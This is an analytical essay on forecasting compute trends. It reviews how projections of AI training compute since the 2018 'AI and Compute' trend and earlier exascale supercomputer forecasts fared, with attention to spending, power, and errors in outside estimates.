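In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) priced the trend at the rates Google charged for its AI chips. One training run on the trend line would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the computing bought per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would come only 11 months later. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already, and called even a $13 billion model "improbable in the near term".

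The prediction that the trend would not last was correct. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling in record training compute between 2018 and 2021, so the trend had already faltered. No training run has cost as much as the US GDP.

But spending has grown far past the limits they had in mind. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, with $600–700 billion projected for 2026. The 2026 projection averages at least $150 billion per company, more than seven times Carey's private ceiling. One site, Colossus 2, has probably cost more than twice that ceiling.

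Comparing the cost of a data centre with that of a training run, however, is unfair to Lohn and Musser without an adjustment. If $49 billion of equipment lasts three years, the chip lifespan they assumed, a run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for a hundred days would use up about $4.5 billion of it. This is more than the cost of the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, another of their yardsticks, but well below the cost of finding the Higgs boson. Their doubt about a $13 billion model may therefore have held up better than the capital spending suggests.

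Lohn and Musser argued that the growth rate couldn't last, so they expected future progress to depend more on algorithms and applications than on scaling up computing power. That conclusion was weak, because showing that a rate can't last sets an upper limit on the forecast but doesn't establish which rate comes next. Growth did slow, but it remained exponential and very fast. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argued by contrast that private companies could pay for very large further growth without government help, and so far the spending supports that view.

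Carey also based the spending ceiling on budgets that existed in 2018. The most a company will spend depends on what it and its investors expect to earn from the machine, and those expectations rose as the machines grew.

### Years until the budget reaches a ceiling

The same kind of calculation is still useful, provided that the forecaster tries more than one ceiling. If a budget doubles every year,

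years until the ceiling = log₂(ceiling / current budget)

Suppose the largest machine costs $50 billion in late 2026 and the budget doubles every year. The budget would then reach a ceiling of $200 billion in late 2028. The table assumes that it stays flat after that, while price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate implied by Pilz and colleagues.

| Ceiling for one machine | Years until the budget reaches it | Growth in speed over ten years |
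|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 2.0 | 62 times |
| $700 billion | 3.8 | 220 times |
| $7 trillion | 7.1 | 2,200 times |
| None | – | 16,000 times |

The second ceiling assumes that all four companies' capital spending for 2026, at the top of the projected range, goes into one machine. The third is roughly a fifth of what the US economy produces in a year. Even that unrealistically high ceiling reduces the ten-year projection to a seventh of the straight-line projection.

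A tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by 3.3 years. In Carey's calculation the same error moved it by little more than one year, because costs were rising much faster. A ceiling is therefore less useful for predicting dates when growth is slower. Growth in real budgets would probably also slow gradually instead of stopping abruptly, which would make the bend in the curve harder to spot.

Spending growth already shows some signs of strain. Capital spending by the four companies grew by 84% in 2025, and the 2026 projection implies growth of 45–69%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an analysis from June which projected that the combined capital spending of these companies and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need reserves, borrowing or other outside money to keep increasing their spending. Another Epoch study, published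 in August and focused on the AI company Anthropic, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two findings are compatible, because lenders may be willing to fund this growth for years before they stop.

The cost of the largest site has also grown faster than total spending, rising about fivefold in the nineteen months between Colossus and Colossus 2. Some of the recent growth in record machines therefore comes from companies concentrating their spending at fewer sites, which can't continue once one site takes most of a company's budget.

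### Electricity and construction time

Power may limit the growth of record AI machines before money does. Doubling Colossus 2's 1.7 gigawatts every year for ten years gives about 1,700 gigawatts for a single site. Epoch AI (2025) equates 30 gigawatts with 5% of the average load on the US grid, so the site would need nearly three times that load. Extending a straight line through record AI machines implicitly assumes that this much power will be available.

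The 9 gigawatts projected for 2030 are less outlandish, at about 1.5% of the average US load, but delivering that much power to one place is difficult. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* describes a project in Utah called Stratos that would draw 9 gigawatts if fully built, more than the whole state uses. Opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start of work, and its backers now talk of starting with 1.5 gigawatts. SpaceX wants up to 6 gigawatts for a site in Arizona. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has asked the county to postpone its vote. Companies can avoid waiting for a slow grid by generating their own electricity, and Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceX is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant.

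Chips look like less of a constraint. According to Morales, SpaceX is approaching 1.44 million chips across all its sites. Pilz and colleagues project that one machine in 2030 will use two million, which they estimate would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production.

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre and two to three years to build one costing $10–30 billion. If each tenfold increase in size adds a year to construction, growth slows even when money is plentiful. SpaceX is a partial counterexample because it says it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, though the site took much longer to reach its present size.

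Sites now under construction give some evidence about the next two years. The largest that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment by mid-2028. If nothing bigger appears before then, the power record will take about 22 months to double, compared with ten months since mid-2024. But something bigger could easily appear. Elon Musk wrote on 6 December that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days, which Winer calculates would bring it to about 2,500 megawatts. Epoch projects 1,776 megawatts for early 2027.

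The list of sites is much less informative for 2030. According to Kiplinger, the largest data centre expected that year is OpenAI's site in New Mexico, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of what the trend predicts. But Epoch lists a project only once construction has started, and the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Construction of the June 2030 record holder may not start until 2028. Known plans are therefore closer to a lower limit than to a forecast, although some will run late.

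If power does limit the size of single sites, companies can spread one training run over several, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done. They can also train for longer. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.4 times a year in the length of the largest runs, and at that rate a run in 2030 would last 16 months. Either way, the largest training run could keep growing after the largest machine has stopped growing, and a forecaster who cares about training runs would have to add up a company's sites instead of ranking them.

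## The 2018 trend in AI training compute and what followed

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated the training compute of 15 prominent AI systems and found that it had grown 300,000-fold in about five years. The line of best fit doubled every 3.43 months, according to the chart caption reproduced by AI Impacts. At that rate, training compute would grow elevenfold in a year and 34-billion-fold in ten.

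The 2018 trend is probably the most influential one drawn through record AI training runs. It failed almost immediately, and later researchers have reanalysed it and shown why.

### Fifteen systems chosen for their size

The first system on the chart was AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and the one that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. The chart included only systems that were fairly well known, "used a lot of compute for their time", and had enough published detail for an estimate. The second condition nearly limits the chart to record-setting systems. Important systems could be left off because they took little compute to train, and an appendix lists six of them. One is the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training it took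 about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways. When a paper described the system fully, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example, tripled the count to cover the corrections that follow each example, and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by about a third of the chips' peak speed, since they assumed the chips ran at that rate. For AlexNet the two methods agree to within 10%, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The published figures for Google's translation system described a smaller experiment than the production model, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied their estimate by 32, which is halfway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error on a chart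 that covers a factor of 300,000.

In the same worked examples, most of the growth came from using more chips. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from 2016, ran on 800 chips for 28 days and used about 5,400 times as much compute. The number of chips rose 400-fold, while longer training contributed a factor of 5 and faster chips a factor of only 2.7. Before 2014, few researchers had the software to train on many chips at once, so much of the trend consisted of AI developers starting to use numbers of chips they could already have bought. Another 400-fold increase would have required 320,000 chips.

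Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends can't settle how long growth will continue, but that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They expected new chips and better ways of dividing up the work to help sustain it, and thought that companies could afford several more years of it. That was reasonable in 2018, although many readers remembered the doubling time better than the caution.

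### The trend after 2017

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the first serious check of the trend, which Alex Lyzhov made in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, was the largest training run of its year, but it used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by about 550 over that period, so the forecast was about 370 times too high.

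Lyzhov's own post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, gives a lower figure for the shortfall, roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute. A training run using that much compute would still have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, compared with perhaps $5–12 million for GPT-3.

For a while it was unclear whether the trend had ended, because the answer depended on one system, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which appeared in 2019 and plays the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation had put its training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have kept the trend roughly on course. Lyzhov calculated 2 × 10²³, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with circuit boards that hold several chips, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²².

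The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest. Most of the disagreement came from one sentence in a DeepMind blog post, which gave the length of the training and the number of chips for each agent (a separately trained copy of the player). The high estimate assumed that 600 agents had all trained for the full 14 days. Lyzhov, who thought DeepMind had added the agents one after another, used figures from a later paper instead. A forecaster who fitted a line in 2019 would have found either that the trend was continuing or that it had stalled, depending on how they read that sentence.

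### Refitting the trend with more systems

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They included a system if it advanced the state of the art and was also widely cited, historically important or in significant use. For the newest systems, they had to rely on judgement. Large systems are more likely to meet these criteria, even though size isn't one of them.

They also divided the recent systems into two groups. "Large-scale" systems used exceptionally high compute for their time, beginning with the first version of AlphaGo in late 2015, and "regular-scale" systems were the rest. Among the fits they report are these:

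| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time in months (95% range) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 0.48 |
| All | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 0.36 |
| All | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 0.60 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 0.95 |
| Large-scale | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 0.68 |
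| Regular-scale | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 24 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 0.48 |
| Regular-scale | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 47 | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 0.46 |

The first row covers the same years as *AI and Compute* with twice as many systems, and its doubling time is close to the original 3.4 months, so Amodei and Hernandez measured the trend in that period about right. But the range of 2.8 to 6.2 months is wide. Over the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, the shorter doubling time gives growth of about 2,000 times and the longer one gives 32 times. The actual growth of 1.5 times is far below even the lower figure because the range covers only uncertainty about the past slope, not the chance that the slope would change.

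The line through the seven large-scale systems has an R² of 0.95, meaning it accounts for 95% of the variation in the data, but it gave the worst forecast. Extended from the end of 2017 to February 2022, it reaches about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. The line through the next fifteen large-scale systems reaches 6 × 10²³ on that date, so the forecast was about 50,000 times too high. Even with the slowest doubling time in the stated range, 3.5 months, it would have been 10,000 times too high. The line through all 31 systems fit much more loosely, with an R² of 0.48, and its forecast was about 120 times higher than the later line through all systems.

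Seven points covering just over two years can lie close to a line even when there is no lasting trend. Several of these points represent successive versions of DeepMind's Go program, so the slope partly measures how quickly DeepMind scaled up one project.

In the table, the doubling time for all systems is 3.7 months in the first period and 4.5 in the second, but 5.7 over the two together, which is longer than either. This can happen because separately fitted lines don't have to meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ operations in December 2017, and the second starts in the same month at 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 20 times lower. Very large systems near the end of the first period had pulled its line up. Someone who quoted only the two separate doubling times would conclude that growth had slowed a little, and would miss the drop.

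### One slowing trend or two trends mixed together

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings of these numbers. In the first, training compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. In the second, a few rich companies began training systems about a hundred times larger than everyone else's in late 2015, while regular-scale systems kept growing as before. If the second reading is right, *AI and Compute* combined the two groups in one trend line, with small early systems at one end and large later ones at the other.

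A rough calculation shows that mixing regular-scale and larger systems could produce the published slope. Regular-scale systems doubled every 5.7 months over the whole decade, which is 0.63 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Moving from that group to one using a hundred times more compute adds 2 OOM, or 0.39 OOM per year over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Together these give 1.03 OOM per year, a doubling time of 3.5 months. A forecaster who extended that line would have assumed another hundredfold jump every five years.

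Sevilla and colleagues favour the second reading. Training compute for regular-scale systems grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2017, which a general slowdown doesn't explain. They also point to a sharp change in funding. By rough outside estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million in 2017, AlphaStar $12 million in 2019 and GPT-3 $4.6 million in 2020. If those figures are roughly right, DeepMind spent far more on a Go program than OpenAI spent on the largest language model three years later, and the record stalled because nobody was eager to spend more than DeepMind had.

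The case for two trends depends on how the systems are grouped. Sevilla and colleagues report that they first picked out the large-scale systems by looking at the chart, then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. Under this threshold, a system counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published around the same time. They classed about twenty systems as large-scale and name thirteen that could reasonably go in either group.

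Choosing by eye is risky because splitting a single noisy trend into high and low points reduces the scatter in each group, so a line will fit each group better than one line fits them all. A close fit after the sorting is therefore no evidence that two trends exist. The person sorting also knows what happened later, but in 2018 nobody could have known whether AlphaGo Zero was an outlier or the first of many such systems.

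Sevilla and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 raises the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32 and lengthens their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The estimated slope for the large-scale group therefore depends little on the threshold, although this test can't establish that there were two groups.

### The record-setting systems and AlphaGo

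In an appendix to the same paper, Sevilla and colleagues fit lines to the record-setting systems alone, but they warn against relying on such fits because outliers are likely to dominate them. Their own results support this warning. For the seven systems that set records between 2016 and 2022, the fitted doubling time is 8.5 months, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 19.3 months. Over ten years, the slow end of that range gives growth of about 74 times and the fast end about 5 × 10¹⁵ times, a range too wide to be of any use.

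Two of the seven records were AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero. In the dataset, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. No system used more than AlphaGo Zero until August 2021. Leaving out both Go programs shortens the doubling time to 7.5 months and raises R² from 0.66 to 0.93. It also increases the number of records from seven to nine, because four smaller systems then become records. An extreme system therefore distorts a record series both by adding a point far from the trend and by excluding later systems that would have shown ordinary growth continuing.

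As with the supercomputers, the direction of the distortion depends on where the outlier falls in the window. AlphaGo Zero made growth look fast in 2018, when it was at the end of the data, but it makes growth look slow in a window from 2016 to 2022, where it is near the beginning.

The appendix also contains two errors in its doubling times. The text gives a doubling time of one year when the AlphaGo systems are included, but the table gives 8.5 months. Over ten years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the first rate and about 18,000-fold at the second. The table's slope of 0.4 orders of magnitude per year agrees with 8.5 months, so the one-year figure is probably a loose rounding or left over from an earlier version. For the fit without AlphaGo, the upper limit of the doubling time is 7.1 months, which must be a misprint because it is lower than the median of 7.6.

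Even GPT-3's place in the series depends on whose estimates a forecaster uses. In Lyzhov's comparison, GPT-3 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero and so set a record. In the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero held the record for fifteen months after GPT-3 came out. They expect most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two, and the gap between these two systems is smaller than that.

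### Faster growth after 2022

The slowdown of 2018 to 2021 was as unreliable a basis for forecasts as the boom before it. By 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

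Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it can be used to test the earlier fits. The next table starts from 10²⁴ operations in February 2022, where the record line of Sevilla and colleagues ends, and uses each doubling time to project growth over the 41 months to Grok 4's release.

| Source of the doubling time | Months | Forecast for July 2025 (operations) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven records, as given in the text | 12 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 47 times too low |
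| Seven records, as given in the table | 8.5 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 18 times too low |
| Nine records, without the two AlphaGo systems | 7.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 11 times too low |
| All 93 systems since AlexNet | 5.7 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 times too low |
| *AI and Compute* | 3.4 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 9 times too high |

The fit to all 93 systems did best, and the fits to the record series did worse regardless of how AlphaGo was treated. This is only one test, and the ranking could have come out differently. But it supports the warning in the appendix, because the 93 systems included many ordinary ones whose training compute kept growing steadily while the record stood still.

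The test also slightly favors the fast forecasts because it ends on the day of a new record. If no larger run appeared between Grok 4 and December 2026, the same 500-fold growth is spread over 58 months instead of 41, and the doubling time rises from 4.6 months to 6.5.

Epoch AI's present method avoids some of the problems with records. It follows the models that were among the five largest when they came out, so one outlier like AlphaGo doesn't hide the other models. But growth of 4 times a year multiplies compute by about a million over ten years, while 6 times a year multiplies it by about 60 million. Even that range assumes a steady trend, which may soon change. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. It expects the largest runs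 to reach that limit around 2027. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth will fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

### When the largest run stopped producing the best model

Amodei and Hernandez chose compute per training run because they thought it was the measure most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The measure worked well for several years. Each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that if GPT-5 had followed this pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

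Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as mathematics and coding. Until 2024, most developers had used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. New methods then made post-training so effective that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could use a tenth of the pretraining compute and get the same performance. These methods were hard to apply to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors, so it applied them to a smaller model.

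Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch's figure for growth in the largest runs, 5 times a year, comes to 56 times over the same period. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used much more compute but did not clearly outperform their rivals. A chart of record runs therefore kept rising while the compute used by the best models barely grew, and a forecaster who used the record trend to estimate the best models' compute would have overestimated it by more than a factor of ten.

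Epoch expected the old pattern to return with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It also pointed out that "training compute" is becoming hard to define. If a company uses a large model to write training material for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large model.

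The final training run is also a small part of what companies spend on computing for research. Epoch AI estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, with most of the rest going to experiments and other development work. A company can therefore make its largest run much bigger or smaller without changing its total computing, by shifting computing between experiments and the final run.

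### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of training compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would give about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026, more than 25 times what most of that year's Claude models used.

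Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

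The disclosure doesn't refute Epoch's trend for the largest runs, because it covers one company and "most" allows for a few much larger models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) repeats the 10²⁶ figure without identifying the models below it, and Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable series, may well be above it. But the disclosure casts doubt on any chart that relies on outside estimates of recent Claude models. Willison (2025) had already quoted a correction by the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

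### How an outside estimate goes wrong

In 2018 the papers usually described the system, so Amodei and Hernandez could count its operations. Leading companies now publish much less, and estimators have to work backwards. Their usual formula for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and only those it uses for each token are counted. Tokens are the pieces of words it reads. The 6 comes from the same reasoning that Amodei and Hernandez used. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, and these two operations are tripled to include the corrections.

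Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov lowered that estimate after the disclosure, in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations for the original guess of 650 billion parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, and 0.7 × 10²⁶ for the new guess of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter.

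Two modest changes cut the estimate by a factor of four. The number of tokens is calculated as a multiple of the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. Reducing the size by a factor of 1.44 therefore reduces compute by a factor of 2.1, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. Nesov had inferred the size partly from Anthropic's prices and profit margins, which adds more room for error. The new figure is also a guess, adjusted to fit one known upper limit.

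As with machines missing from the TOP500, a constant percentage error would leave the slope correct. But the old estimates are probably good, since they rest on published details, and the recent ones are probably worse. Suppose the first estimates in a six-year window are right and the last are three times too high. If a line joining the ends shows growth of 5 times a year, the true rate is 4.2, and a ten-year projection is about six times too high. In a two-year window, the same error turns a true rate of 2.9 into an apparent 5, and the ten-year projection is more than 200 times too high.

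The published ranges don't account for errors that the estimates share. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors by multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two, making thousands of such adjustments in all, and refitting the line. That works well for independent errors, which partly cancel. But if estimators all assume the same number of tokens per parameter, or the same chip efficiency, and that assumption is wrong, their estimates will err in the same direction. Adding more models from the same company doesn't reduce that error.

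Charting only the records makes errors in outside estimates matter more, because the model with the highest estimate is often one whose compute somebody has overestimated. Suppose five companies train models with exactly the same compute, and outsiders' errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. The largest of the five estimates will on average be 2.2 times too high, and a chart of records would show only that estimate. A forecaster can guard against this by marking which points come from published details and which are outside guesses, then dividing the recent guesses by three and fitting the line again.

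## What happened to earlier forecasts made from record machines

In June 2008 Roadrunner became the first machine to lead the TOP500 at more than a petaflop/s. According to Konyukhov and Moskovsky, people in 2007 and 2008 extrapolated the long-term trend in the lists to predict an exascale machine, a thousand times faster, by 2018. Frontier, the first exascale machine on the list, arrived in mid-2022. About ten years before Roadrunner, three well-known writers on the future of AI had used similar trend lines to predict when computers would match the human brain's processing power. All these forecasts named a speed and a year, so their errors can be calculated.

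### The first exaflop machine

Anyone can redo the exascale forecast by extending a line from the CM-5's 59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993 through the top speed on a later list to an exaflop/s. The table compares the dates this gives for five later lists with Frontier's debut in June 2022.

| Line from the CM-5 to | Date for an exaflop/s | Years too early |
|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, June 2008 | January 2019 | 3.4 |
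| K computer, June 2011 | October 2018 | 3.7 |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | July 2018 | 3.9 |
| Tianhe-2, November 2015 | August 2021 | 0.8 |
| Summit, June 2018 | January 2022 | 0.4 |

The first three dates lie within six months of each other, which probably made the forecast look well established, but the three lines share most of their data. The extra years made the forecast slightly worse because growth was unusually fast in that period. The date then moved by three years between June 2013 and November 2015, only because Tianhe-2 stayed in first place throughout.

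Being three or four years out doesn't sound bad for a forecast made ten years ahead, but the same error looks worse as a speed. The 2008 line reaches 0.68 exaflop/s in June 2018. Summit led that month at 0.122, so the forecast was 5.6 times too high. The two ways of stating the error are linked:

years late ≈ error in OOM / growth in OOM per year

A factor of 5.6 is 0.75 orders of magnitude. A series would take 2.7 years to grow by that much at the growth rate up to 2008, but almost five years at the rate through the last five record-setting machines. Forecasters who state their errors in years therefore look more accurate when growth is fast.

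DARPA, the US defence research agency, hoped for an exascale machine by 2015, an official target that would have required growth about 50% faster than the trend on a logarithmic scale. In 2008, experts led by the computer scientist Peter Kogge studied the idea and, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, agreed that nobody could do it without changing the course of supercomputer technology. Slides by Al Geist, who worked on Frontier at Oak Ridge, list four obstacles: power, hardware failures, the need for a billion operations at once, and the demands of moving data. In 2009 there was serious concern that exascale might be impossible.

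*Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares the 2008 exascale study with Frontier, the machine that Oak Ridge eventually built. The 2008 group sketched a design for 2015 with 166 million simple cores that would have drawn 67 megawatts, far above the 20-megawatt goal. Summit achieved almost exactly the energy efficiency assumed in that sketch, but in 2018, three years later than planned. Kogge and Dally calculate that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit would have reached about an exaflop/s that year, using about 67 megawatts.

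A buyer could probably have met the 2018 date by spending enough. If Summit cost $200 million, as Pilz and colleagues estimate, 6.7 Summits would have cost about $1.3 billion, more than twice the price of Frontier, the exascale machine Oak Ridge got four years later, which drew about 21 megawatts. The date was missed as much because of what buyers would spend on hardware and electricity as because of what chipmakers could build.

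The pandemic explains little of the delay, because the forecast was already 5.6 times too high in June 2018. The pandemic did cause supply problems, which staff interviewed for insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022) consistently named as the biggest obstacle of the previous two years. They spent hundreds of hours on the phone to secure Frontier's 60 million parts.

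Frontier also met only part of the original goal. The 2008 group wanted a thousandfold gain over petascale machines in overall capability, including memory capacity and the speed of memory and networks. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, memory capacity per unit of computing speed fell more than tenfold. Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier achieved the exascale goals for programs that mostly do arithmetic, but not for those limited by memory. A forecast of exascale in the broader sense had therefore still not come true in 2022.

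### The bet between Simon and Lippert

Horst Simon, a TOP500 editor at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bet $1,000 in 2010 that nobody would have an exascale machine by 2019. Thomas Lippert, head of the supercomputing centre at Jülich in Germany, accepted the bet. Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future* reports that they doubled the stakes at a conference in Hamburg the following June, at Lippert's suggestion. By then, most people expected the first exascale machine in 2019.

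Their disagreement in Hamburg was mainly about money and organisation. Simon thought the US budget had too little room for the necessary research and that agencies would struggle to coordinate their programmes. He complained that everyone was talking about exascale "but nobody is doing anything about it". Lippert pointed to Europe, where three exascale research projects had just won funding.

In TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, from May 2013, Simon set out the terms of his bet with Lippert. Lippert would win if a machine led the TOP500 with a Linpack speed above one exaflop/s by November 2019. Summit led that list at 0.149 exaflop/s, so Simon won. Two Chinese systems reportedly disappeared from a provisional list that year, but at about 0.26 and 0.32 exaflop/s, they were also too slow for Lippert to win.

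Lippert's lost bet is weaker evidence against trend forecasts than it looks. In June 2011, the trend from the CM-5 to the K computer projected a record of 2.1 exaflop/s in November 2019. If yearly growth follows a random walk with shocks of 0.21 orders of magnitude (estimated from data up to 2014), the chance of reaching at least one exaflop/s by then was about two in three. A forecaster using that model would have sided with Lippert and expected to lose such bets about a third of the time. Under the same model, a record as low as Summit's had only about a 6% chance, which is stronger evidence that growth had slowed than the lost bet itself.

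Simon made a more technical argument in 2013, that "straight line" extrapolation was wrong because the technology behind the trend was about to change. Clock speeds had stopped rising around 2004, so further growth had to come from more processors working in parallel. Three designs were competing: powerful general-purpose processors, large numbers of simple low-power cores, and accelerators, which are specialised chips such as graphics processors. Nobody knew which would reach exascale. Memory was growing more slowly than computing speed, and moving data would soon take more energy than calculating with it.

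Power was central to the argument, but Simon's numbers for it were wrong. He said the most efficient system needed one to two megawatts per petaflop/s, or at least a gigawatt for an exascale machine. The K computer needed about 1.2 megawatts per petaflop/s, but it was not the most efficient system. Four months earlier, The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* had reported that Titan, then ranked first, needed just over 8 megawatts for almost 18 petaflop/s, or less than half a megawatt per petaflop/s.

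The same article understates the power an exascale version of Titan would need. It multiplies Titan's power by 18 to get 144 megawatts, but reaching an exaflop/s would take about 56 Titans and 450 megawatts. Its estimated electricity bill of $450 million a year is consistent with the higher figure, at about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Simon also expected efficiency to stop improving without new technology. He saw the recent gains as a one-time benefit of switching to accelerators and simpler cores, and said "There is no more magic". Efficiency kept improving for at least another decade. Konyukhov and Moskovsky found that the median efficiency of machines with more than a quarter of the leader's speed rose from 2.1 gigaflop/s per watt in June 2013 to 39.5 in June 2024. LineShine draws about 42.2 megawatts (Associated Press, 2026). That is 0.019 megawatts per petaflop/s, between a fiftieth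 and a hundredth of Simon's figure.

Simon's warning fits the latest record better. LineShine delivers about 52 gigaflop/s per watt, the same as Frontier four years earlier. It set its record by using more electricity, drawing twice as much power as Frontier did at its debut to run twice as fast. It uses only general-purpose processors, so it is a poor guide to the best efficiency available.

In the 2013 interview, Simon also said he was willing to bet that all of the top ten would use accelerators by 2015. He would have lost, because Sequoia and the K computer, ranked third and fourth in November 2015, had none. In 2026, a machine without accelerators leads the list.

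The power argument has since been applied to zettascale, a thousand times exascale. Kogge and Dally judged a zettascale machine in 2036 infeasible on Linpack because the arithmetic alone would take 2–3 gigawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site should have 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment by mid-2028. That much power is now conceivable, although the companies that can afford it have little use for 64-bit arithmetic. A power argument can set a good upper limit only if the forecaster also knows how much power the richest buyer will want.

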